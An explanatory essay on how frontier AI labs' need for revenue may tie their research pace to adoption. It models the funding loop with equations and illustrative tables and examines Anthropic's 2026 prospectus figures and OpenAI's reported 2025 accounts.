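# How Frontier AI Labs' Need for Revenue Ties Their Research to the Market

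## The claim that labs can only advance as fast as they can sell

Frontier labs train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The largest labs now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power they use to train, test and run AI models, and that spending keeps growing. One view of AI progress holds that a lab can keep paying for compute only by selling more and more of what it makes. On this view, if firms and households adopt AI slowly, research inside the labs has to slow down too.

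### What a lab buys, and why the bill grows

In a training run, thousands of chips work for weeks or months to set a model's weights, the numerical values that make it up. These runs get the most attention, but they are a smaller part of the research bill than one might expect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates. One, by Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI, is that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and the rest went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly produce the weights of a public product.

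Research compute also includes a lab's use of its own models, for instance to write code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the starting share, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that the share is still low compared with staff and experiments.

Serving, or inference, means running a finished model to answer customers. Every answer takes chip time, so the cost of serving rises with sales, whereas a lab pays for research whether or not anyone buys the result. Staff are another expense, with researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models, according to a 2024 estimate. Headcount at the frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

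Progress gets more expensive because capability has tended to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor, from a larger base each time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many standard tests into a single score for a model's capability. A line that Cunningham and colleagues fit to Epoch's data implies that each additional point takes about 17% more training compute if methods stay the same. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Without better methods, that gain would take nearly twelve times the training compute.

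In practice, better methods account for a good share of AI progress. By one widely used estimate, they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Even so, labs have kept using more compute. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the world's stock of AI computing power now doubles about every seven months. The price of computation is also falling, so spending grows more slowly than compute, but it still grows.

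Companies and newspapers often quote revenue as a run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A lab that sells $2 billion in June has a run rate of $24 billion, regardless of what it sold from January to May. When sales grow fast, the run rate is much higher than the revenue a company has actually received over the past year. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to the Epoch AI data that Cunningham and colleagues use. At that pace, a company's December run rate is more than one and a half times its revenue for the year.

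### Why customers might be slow

The best-known case for slow adoption is the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to cover even technologies as important as electricity, and they expect AI to spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, through stages that each take time. Invention produces a new method, innovation turns it into a useful application, and diffusion is the technology's spread into use by firms, households and governments. In an example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the next large language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms widely adopt the tool.

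In his World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the sequence into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. His example of early adoption is a person making simple apps with AI's help. Adaptation is harder because organisations and laws have to change, often by collective decision. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the downsides of the delay.

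The guide, from September 2025, also contains a distinction much of their case depends on, that "deployment is not diffusion". A lab can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but that doesn't determine whether they use it, for how long or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. So part of the delay came from a clumsy product, which OpenAI fixed with one release, and not from people's slowness to change their habits.

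Their thesis is about AI's effects on the world, and they don't predict that research will stall. They expect that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Under that thesis alone, a lab could still advance quickly while everyone else lags.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing on automated research still leaves that room. They doubt that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, in how it is built and deployed. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. Their view of the timing is now dated, because by September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues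 saw signs that AI systems were speeding up AI research, although their rough calibration put the effect too low to sustain itself. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, restated the speed limits as an argument about jobs and economic impact.

Narayanan and Kapoor have said less about lab revenue. Their 2025 guide comes closest, remarking that AI companies are reluctantly coming to accept that success may lie in building products and fostering adoption, and that a race to superintelligence may not remove the barriers for them. They mention OpenAI engineers who work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on advice about pesticide use. This is a claim about how labs will make money, and they do not go on to say that slow sales limit what a lab can spend on research.

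### The funding argument

Someone who wants that further conclusion has to add premises about money. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Progress at the frontier takes a compute bill that grows steeply from year to year.
2. A lab pays the bill either from sales or from outside capital, meaning money from shareholders, lenders, suppliers, a parent company or a state.
3. Whoever supplies outside capital does so in expectation of later sales, and stops when sales disappoint.
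4. A lab's sales grow only as fast as firms, households and governments put AI to use.
5. That spread is slow, and better models do little to hurry it, because the obstacles lie in products, habits, organisations and law.

Therefore capability inside a lab cannot run far ahead of adoption outside it for long.

The first two premises describe one side of a funding loop, in which better models bring in revenue, labs spend that revenue on compute, and the compute yields better models. The premises come from different writers, and the fifth is from Narayanan and Kapoor. Scott Alexander disputes it in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, where he argues against the claims that AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Alexander also co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems far surpass the best humans at every mental task within a year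 of fully automating coding.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* supports the first premise and partly supports the fourth. It argues that AI progress comes mainly from building more compute, and that most of the money is in ordinary work, because the economy spends about 20 times as much on wages for that work as on research staff. This is a good reason to think that the largest revenues require wide adoption, but it does not show that any one lab needs revenues that large.

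The third premise seems weakest to me on timing, because investors pay now for sales they expect later. Cunningham and colleagues say that labs' budgets come largely from investors' expectations rather than from current revenue. Those expectations can survive years of low sales or collapse while sales are still rising. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the words "for long", and none of the five premises specifies how long that is.

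### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version of the claim that labs depend on sales is that they cannot progress without revenue. At small scale this is false. Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that aims to build self-improving AI, had fewer than 30 employees and no released product when it raised $650 million (The Next Web, *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million*, 2026). But $650 million is far less than a frontier lab spends in a year, and the claim is more plausible for large sums over many years. Cunningham and colleagues list a version of it among the arguments against an acceleration: productivity might grow too slowly to support continued investment in AI research, so that the field would "run out of GDP". They do not hold that revenue is strictly necessary. In their equations, AI research can accelerate without affecting the economy if better models help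 enough in finding better algorithms.

A more moderate version says that revenue sets the speed of progress, so a lab with weak sales still advances, but later than it would have. Cunningham and colleagues come closest to stating this version. They write that if compute still matters, "even minor frictions in model deployment will slow revenue growth and further scaling". They limit the claim to the case where progress still depends on adding compute.

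In the mildest version of the claim, customers' money decides what a lab works on but may not affect its overall pace. Epoch AI suspects that labs will earn more by automating ordinary office tasks than by building research assistants of Nobel-laureate quality, which implies that profit-seeking labs will direct their researchers toward office tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly read GPT-5 as a release that put ease of use ahead of a leap in capability. Following customers' money need not hold a lab back, however. Programmers, for example, will pay for a model that writes good code, which the lab's own researchers also want.

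Progress is also limited by the need to learn from real-world use, which is separate from the need for revenue. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says that learning to handle rare and awkward cases "will often need to happen within real organizations doing real tasks". *Lab vs. Life*, by Second Thoughts, contains a stricter reading of the original essay, in which each round of progress has to wait until the previous one is in wide use. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a lab cut off from the economy would lack the problems its models need to practise on. Reed observes that people who expect fast progress usually think slow adoption matters only because outsiders stay unaware and labs may find it harder to raise money. A lab with unlimited cash would avoid the funding problem but would still need real-world problems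 for its models to practise on.

### Why it matters for AI risk

If a lab has to keep selling its work to pay for further research, the public meets new capabilities more or less as they arrive, and governments, employers and security teams get some practice with weaker systems before stronger ones appear. Without that need, a lab could keep its best systems for internal use, and a wide gap could open between what the lab has and what outsiders know about.

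Ajeya Cotra, who works on risks from advanced AI, told Narayanan that this second world worries her most. She fears that companies will apply AI almost exclusively to further AI research, that the change could take only a few years, and that people outside will feel it suddenly, with too little time for a robust policy response. Narayanan expects the effects on the rest of the world to be gradual whatever happens inside the companies. But when Cotra asked him to imagine seeing all of the labs' internal records and finding that AI systems had risen to team leader, handled procurement and moved large sums of money, he said this would "substantially change" his views. He added that such transparency would itself help keep the change gradual, since outsiders could watch it happen.

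Some figures published since then partly support this. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This shows heavy internal use of its models but gives little evidence about whether the company lets them make decisions.

Visibility also does not ensure safety. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, so a model on open sale can be dangerous long before most firms have worked out how to use it.

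Five things could make a lab's research less dependent on broad sales. A small group of customers might pay enough to fund research long before most firms use AI. Investors might keep funding labs ahead of sales. A parent company could cover the cost from its advertising or cloud computing profits, and a state could do so for security or prestige. A lab's own AI systems might also find better algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of compute, which would speed up research without new money.

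## The funding loop as a model

The funding argument, stated only in words, does not show how far a lab's research can outpace its sales, or for how long. Three equations make it possible to calculate both. They describe a single lab year by year and leave out a great deal, but most disputes about the funding loop are about the size of one of the quantities in them.

### Three equations

Money for research compute comes from sales or from outside:

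$$B_t = s\,Y_t + F_t$$

*B* is what the lab spends on research compute in year *t*, and *Y* is its revenue that year. *s* is the share of revenue left for research compute after the lab pays for serving customers, staff and everything else. *F* is outside capital. If *F* is zero, customers pay for all of the research compute.

Compute and better methods then raise capability, which the ECI measures:

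$$\text{ECI}_t = \text{ECI}_0 + 6.5\,\ln\left(\frac{T_t}{T_0}\cdot\frac{A_t}{A_0}\right)$$

*T* is the compute that the money buys, and the subscript 0 marks the starting year. *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the compute that a given capability requires, so a method that needs half the chips doubles *A*. They estimate the slope at 6.5, which means each extra point takes about 17% more compute. A tenfold increase in either *T* or *A* adds about 15 points.

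The equation roughly matches the recent pace of progress. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does, and methods improve threefold a year, capability should rise by 14.9 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because labs have published little about their training compute since 2024.

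Revenue follows capability, after a delay:

$$Y_t = Y_0 \times 10^{\,(\text{ECI}_{t-d}\,-\,\text{ECI}_0)/P}$$

*Y*₀ is what the starting model earns once customers have adopted it. The delay *d* is the number of years adoption takes, and *P* is the number of ECI points that correspond to a tenfold rise in revenue. A small *P* means customers pay much more for a slightly better model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI diffuses slowly bears on both *d* and *P*. If organisations need years to change how they work, *d* is long, and if better models do little to hurry them, *P* is large.

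### Money in the models of self-improvement

Economists have built fuller versions of the same loop. Cunningham and colleagues start with recursive self-improvement on a fixed stock of compute, a loop with no money in it. They then add economic feedback loops. Greater capability raises output, and output pays for more compute, both for training and for experiments and the lab's own use of its models, which raises capability again. (Growth also generates data, a separate input.)

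In their paper, "output" can mean either a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. When it means revenue, a lab can afford more chips as it grows without changing the price of chips much. Cunningham and colleagues call such effects "self-evidently already occurring" and add that these loops could accelerate capability growth even if AI had little effect on the wider economy.

The numbers differ greatly depending on whether the loop is applied to GDP or to AI companies' revenue. For GDP, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three. AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has been tripling every year. The money loop can therefore be strong for a lab but barely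 visible in a country's GDP, at least while AI sales are small compared with everything else firms buy.

In another reading from the same paper, closer to how labs now fund themselves, output can stand for a lab's whole budget, whether it comes from sales or from fundraising. Outside capital then becomes part of the loop, since a better model may bring in investors as well as customers. Investors can also respond in weeks, while a customer might need a year. Cunningham and colleagues would like to know how a lab's cost of raising money changes as its models improve, but they have no credible estimate of it.

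They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when inputs from outside the system, such as the number of human researchers, stop growing. Their condition for it adds up three loops:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}}_{\text{research alone}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D})}_{\text{money for training and data}}+\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}\,(\varepsilon_{\dot A,E}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,K})}_{\text{money for experiments and AI labour}}>1$$

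Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in its subscript changes when the second rises by 1%. *C* is capability, *D* is data, *E* is compute for experiments, and *K* is compute for running AI systems that do research. The dotted *A* is the speed at which algorithms improve.

Money enters through the elasticity of output to capability, which multiplies the second and third terms. If nobody paid more for a better model, both terms would be zero, leaving only the research loop. The second term doesn't involve algorithms. A lab sells a better model and spends the proceeds on more training compute, which makes its next model better. If that term alone exceeded 1, capability would accelerate even without better methods.

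Cunningham and colleagues also assume that spending on compute rises one-for-one with output, so that a lab whose revenue doubles also doubles its investment. In the simpler equations, this means that *s* stays fixed and *F* is either zero or grows in step with sales. But the two sides of the funding argument disagree about whether outside capital moves in step with sales, so this assumption cannot settle the dispute. The paper calibrates the research term but not the two money terms, partly because Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

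Their general method comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which treats research as a network of sectors that feed one another. The method is to tabulate how strongly each accumulating input speeds up the growth of every other, then calculate the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how much the whole network amplifies itself. If it is above 1, growth accelerates. In the paper's simple simulation, fit to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time.

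Davidson and colleagues feed the 5% figure into their simulation as an input, so it doesn't show how long firms would take to reach that level. It does seem to support the view that labs can do without broad adoption, since very little automation outside software was enough. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as task automation advances fast enough, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will.

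*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives money a smaller role. In its minimal model, spending, compute and researchers' effort set a baseline speed but are not part of the loop. Whether improvements build on one another depends on how much each improvement contributes to further research, divided by how fast further progress gets harder. More money speeds up a lab's progress but doesn't change that ratio. This would be right for a lab with a fixed grant. If a lab raises more money every time its models improve, spending belongs inside the loop, and Cunningham and colleagues' model describes the lab better.

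Burtsev's treatment of delay is still useful. If the ratio is 2 and an improvement takes a year to speed up research, the extra gains can at most double each year, no matter how much the lab spends. With a six-month delay, they could double every six months. The same math applies to delayed revenue, so customers who pay well but a year late limit how fast the funding loop can amplify anything.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, represents the funding loop for a whole economy. Investment buys effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute automates a growing share of the tasks that people do, which raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. The single lab in Cunningham and colleagues' second reading can buy chips at a steady price, but in *GATE* each extra unit of compute costs more as total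 investment rises, because the semiconductor supply chain can expand only so fast. If every lab's sales boom at once, some of the revenue will go into higher prices instead of more compute.

The main version of GATE has no investors. Instead, a "social planner", an imaginary benevolent decision-maker, chooses how much to save and invest to give a typical household the most valuable stream of consumption over time. Investors' beliefs enter only through an optional add-on, in which people are unsure how much compute it takes to automate a given share of tasks and revise their views as results arrive. Epoch AI's researchers expect this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. Without the add-on, the planner foresees everything and has no trouble raising money, so compute spending can run years ahead of output whenever future output justifies it. GATE can therefore show when it would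 be worth paying for compute before adoption comes, but not whether a particular lab's backers would do so.

In GATE, a lab can trade training compute for compute at the time of use, within limits, which matters if the lab is short of capital. Roughly 10 to 100 times more compute per use makes up for a training run about ten times smaller. Training is a fixed cost that the lab pays before the first sale, but it can charge the cost of longer running times to customers who want better answers.

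### An illustration: when sales keep pace

Numbers make the three equations easier to judge. What follows is an illustration and not a forecast.

The best available estimate for *P* comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland et al. used revenue as one of three ways to predict when a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. They fitted an exponential curve to the leading lab's revenue run rate as a function of the ECI. Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points, and they estimate that the frontier is now advancing 15 points a year. Taken at face value, this means the leading lab's revenue would grow about tenfold each year.

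They expect growth in Anthropic's run rate, which has been about tenfold a year for several years, to slow soon, and they use five- to sevenfold a year as their median for current growth. At 15 points a year, a tenfold rise would then take 18 to 21 points.

Suppose that a lab's bill for research compute grows 3.8-fold a year. That rate is between the growth of the world's chip stock (3.3-fold) and that of training compute for notable models (four- to fivefold). Spending grows more slowly than compute, so 3.8-fold is a demanding rate for sales to match.

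Revenue grows at least as fast as costs if 10^(15/*P*) is at least 3.8, where *P* is the number of points needed for a tenfold rise in revenue. This holds for *P* up to about 26. The observed value of 15 is well below that limit, as are the more cautious estimates of 18 to 21.

The result depends heavily on how fast capability improves. At Epoch AI's 14 points a year, the break-even value falls only slightly, to 24. But Epoch AI finds that models without lengthy reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. If the whole frontier slowed to that pace while the bill kept growing 3.8-fold a year, sales would grow only 2.5-fold a year, even at the generous slope of 15 points. A technical slowdown therefore hurts a lab that keeps raising its spending more than somewhat reluctant customers would.

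The same figures can be used to estimate the strength of the funding loop in Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration. If revenue rises tenfold per 15 points of capability, the elasticity of revenue to capability times the elasticity of capability to training compute is almost exactly 1. If the tenfold rise takes 26 points, the product is 0.58. The first result would put sales-funded training at the edge of self-sustaining acceleration even if AI gave researchers no help, but the 15-point slope is probably too generous because it attributes all revenue growth to capability.

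### Adding a year's delay

Now let customers take a year, so that revenue reflects the capability of the year before. Take a lab with a research compute bill of $10 billion in year 0, and suppose that its current models, once customers have taken them up, will bring in just enough to cover that bill. Outside capital has to supply the rest:

| Year | Compute bill ($ billion) | Outside capital if revenue grows tenfold a year (*P* = 15) | Outside capital if it grows 5.6-fold (*P* = 20) | Outside capital if it grows 3.8-fold (*P* = 26) |
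|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 38 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2 | 144 | 44 | 88 | 106 |
| 3 | 549 | none | 232 | 404 |
| 4 | 2,085 | none | 307 | 1,536 |

In year 1 the gap is the same in every case, because customers are paying for the year-0 model. After that the cases diverge quickly. With tenfold growth, the lab needs about $81 billion over three years and then covers its own costs. With 5.6-fold growth, which is within the range Lifland and his co-authors think likely, it needs about $664 billion over five years. At the break-even rate, sales never catch up with costs, and outside capital covers 74% of costs every year.

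At the break-even rate, outside capital pays 28% of the bill if customer revenue takes three months to arrive, 49% if it takes six months, and 93% if it takes two years. With a long enough delay, investors pay most of the bill even when sales grow as fast as spending.

The table also shows that no lab could stay on this path for long. A bill that grows 3.8-fold a year goes from $10 billion to more than $2 trillion in four years. Spending growth would have to slow well before then, which would shrink the gap but also slow the rise in capability.

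If investors refused to fill the gap at all, the lab, at the break-even rate, would have to cut its first-year bill from $10 billion to $2.6 billion. By the second equation, 3.8 times less compute sets it back 8.7 points, or about seven months of progress at 15 points a year. The weaker model earns less the following year, which reduces the next bill further. The loss reaches about 14 points in the second year and levels off near 21. From then on the lab improves as fast as a fully funded rival but stays about 16 months behind.

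The calculation supports the moderate version of the claim that labs depend on sales, and it probably understates the damage. It assumes that methods improve at the same speed whatever the lab spends, although researchers need compute to test their ideas. The third equation also leaves out competition, even though a lab 16 months behind would lose many of its customers to the company in front.

### How solid is the link between scores and sales?

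*P* is the weakest part of the illustration because it rests on a correlation over a few years. Since September 2024 the best ECI score has climbed in nearly a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over the same period would fit revenue about as well, including the spread of existing products. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) says that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow, as more people adopted the existing ones. Some of the revenue that seems to come from new capability therefore comes from customers who are only now adopting older capability.

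Products complicate it further. OpenAI reportedly made $28 million in 2022, when its main offering was access to GPT-3. After it added a chat interface and then released GPT-4, its revenue reached $1 billion a year in 2023. According to You and Bye, revenue jumped similarly when coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, became good enough around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If revenue comes in bursts when models cross a threshold of usefulness, a smooth curve fitted to a few bursts will poorly predict the next 15 points.

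Competition also complicates the AI Futures fit, because the "leading lab" is not always the same company. By You and Bye's figures, OpenAI led in August 2025 with a run rate of $13 billion, and by the end of July 2026 Anthropic had reportedly overtaken it with $65 billion. The leader's run rate therefore rose fivefold in about a year, which at the recent pace of the ECI works out to 20 or 21 ECI points per tenfold rise in revenue. Adding the two companies together removes the effect of customers switching between them. Their combined run rate went from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $105 billion in August 2026, while the best ECI score rose from about 143 to 161, or roughly 15 points per tenfold rise.

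Both results are below the break-even value of 26, which is somewhat reassuring. But the combined run rate grew only 3.1-fold in 2024, while the bill grew 3.8-fold. The run rate grew faster than the bill in 2025 and 2026, but two years are too few to establish a lasting pattern. The companies also count revenue differently. When customers buy through a cloud provider, OpenAI books only its own share and Anthropic books the full price, which inflates Anthropic's figure by comparison.

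Lifland and his co-authors note that their curve leaves out other factors, such as the share of compute that a lab uses to serve customers and its profit on each sale. Both affect the first equation as well as the third. If a lab cuts prices to win customers, its revenue can rise while *s*, the share left for research, shrinks. Revenue also reflects only part of AI's value to its users. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment on how much people would have to be paid to give up chatbots, which found that the benefit to consumers was well above the companies' revenue. Labs might someday charge for more of that value, though competition could just as well leave it with customers.

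The ECI may also measure the wrong thing. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that forecasts built on them, including some that use the ECI, overstate what AI can do at work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where the length of real tasks that AI completes has grown much more slowly than such forecasts implied. This doesn't undermine the slope for past years, which already reflects what customers paid for models with those scores. But if the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, as Naam says, each extra point would be worth less to buyers in future, and *P* would rise.

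Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility by distinguishing "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. In that case, the lab's models keep getting better at AI research while customers see little reason to pay more.

*P* will have to rise eventually in any case. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is now about a thousandth of world GDP. You and Bye point out that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal world GDP in about six years, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast. Either revenue growth slows or AI transforms the economy within those six years, in which case slow diffusion would no longer be an issue.

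The pace of 15 points a year may also be out of date. In November 2026 the research nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR guessed AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

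If the estimate is right, a doubling to 30 points a year would make the break-even condition much easier to meet, as long as customers valued the extra points as much as the earlier ones and the bill grew no faster. But with a one-year delay, the lab's sales would follow the old trend for the first year, so the faster research would not yet be visible in its revenue.

For the same reason, past revenue growth cannot show how long the delay is. While capability rises steadily, a delay lowers the whole revenue curve without changing its slope, so a lab with a one-year delay looks the same as a lab with little delay and a smaller market. The observed slope also reflects any delay customers already had, so adding a full year may count part of it twice. The delay becomes visible when the pace of capability growth changes or, less clearly, in the gap between what labs spend and what they earn.

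## Who paid for research so far: the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Until October 2026, outsiders could only estimate how far a frontier lab's spending exceeded its sales. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to list its shares on the Nasdaq. This is the prospectus a company must publish before it sells shares to the American public. It included accounts to the end of June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. OpenAI has filed only a confidential draft. Most of what the public knows about its finances comes from *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), a journalist's report on a leaked copy of its 2025 accounts.

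Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. Auditors checked Anthropic's yearly figures, but companies usually file part-year figures without a full audit, so its 2026 numbers are somewhat less reliable. Auditors also checked OpenAI's 2025 statements, and the Financial Times verified the leak, but OpenAI has not filed them, so Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats them as "reported, not filed". The split of compute between research and customers is an outside estimate. Each company also uses its own formula for run rate. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month's subscriptions times 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

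### Anthropic's revenue and costs

| $ billion | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.59 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.33 | 8.95 | 9.86 |
| Of which serving paying customers | – | 2.38 | – |
| Operating result | −8.06 | −0.69 | −0.57 |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar | −34.3 | −72.4 | −21.9 |
| Net result | −41.97 | −80.75 | −23.29 |
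| Revenue per dollar of compute | 0.63 | 1.82 | 1.72 |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives the revenue and operating results for 2025 and the half-year. The 2025 compute bill comes from a Reuters report in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and the serving cost from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the third-quarter figures from the amended filing.

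The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research, so it is the best single guide to who paid for research. The 2025 loss includes a one-off $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz case, a copyright suit by book authors. The half-year loss combines a first-quarter loss of about $1.7 billion with a second-quarter profit of $974 million, Anthropic's first.

Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports the company's two main reasons. Anthropic rented $5 billion of computing capacity on short contracts, at a much higher price than under its multi-year agreements, and it booked a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

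### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about 90% of it, $72.4 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments rather than from spending. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. Anthropic had raised billions this way from backers such as Amazon and Google, as Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*.

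Suppose a lender holds a note it can convert into 1% of Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, so the value of that 1% rose from about $3.8 billion to about $9.65 billion. The note is a debt on Anthropic's books, so accounting rules require the company to record the increase of almost $6 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no money.

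The rise in Anthropic's value appears as a charge in its own accounts and as profit in its investors' accounts. Amazon booked a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*, and a $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic has recorded this charge every year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts it at $1 billion in 2023 and $5.4 billion in 2024.

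Lenders who convert their notes take a larger share of Anthropic, which leaves the existing owners with a smaller one, but this doesn't use up money that could have gone to research. The operating loss accounts for $0.7 billion of the half-year's net loss, and items outside the running of the business account for the remaining $7.7 billion or so.

### From investors' money to customers' money

To see who paid for Anthropic's research, one can subtract the costs of selling to customers from what customers paid. Most of the figures below come from Tom's Hardware's reading of the prospectus, and the selling costs come from Hindustan Times. The last two steps are subtraction.

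| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Serving paying customers | −1.02 | −2.38 |
| Partner fees and marketing | −0.12 | −3.2 |
| **Left for research and everything else** | **0.02** | **10.7** |
| Research compute, at least | −1.20 | −5.93 |
| Staff, offices and other costs, at most | −0.96 | −5.5 |
| **Shortfall (the operating loss)** | **−2.14** | **−0.69** |

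Anthropic spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving costs in the first half of 2026, and another 20 cents on partner fees and marketing. The partners are mainly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud customers can buy Claude through their existing accounts. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue. The cloud company bills the customer and keeps a fee, which Anthropic records under marketing and partnerships, so the 85% margin after serving costs overstates what Anthropic keeps. After partner fees and marketing, the margin was 66%, up from 2% a year earlier.

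Tom's Hardware calculates the $5.93 billion for research compute by taking the compute bill of $8.95 billion and subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion for people who use Claude free. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides it, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accounting labels. Research compute was probably about two-thirds of the total, and serving paying customers took at most 27%.

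In the first half of 2025, customers' money covered about 2% of research compute and none of the other costs. Investors paid for almost everything that went into the next model. In 2025 as a whole, Anthropic's revenue covered 36% of its $12.65 billion in operating costs, and outside capital covered the rest.

The first half of 2026 was nearly the reverse. After serving and selling costs, revenue from customers came to $10.7 billion, which covered 94% of the $11.4 billion spent on research compute, staff and other costs. Even if the whole shortfall is charged to research compute, customers paid for 88% of that compute.

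In cash terms, customers paid for all of Anthropic's research in the half-year. The company's operating costs include two non-cash items, the shares it gives its staff and some charitable contributions. Without them, it would have had an operating profit of $1.6 billion for the period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for the same period at plus $3.9 billion. Shareholders still bore part of the cost of research staff, because each new share given to staff shrinks the existing owners' stakes.

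Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. On those figures, all of its research since 2021 has used a net total of only about $10 billion of investors' money. Most of what it raised in 2026 has gone into the bank and short-term investments. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more cash at the end of June.

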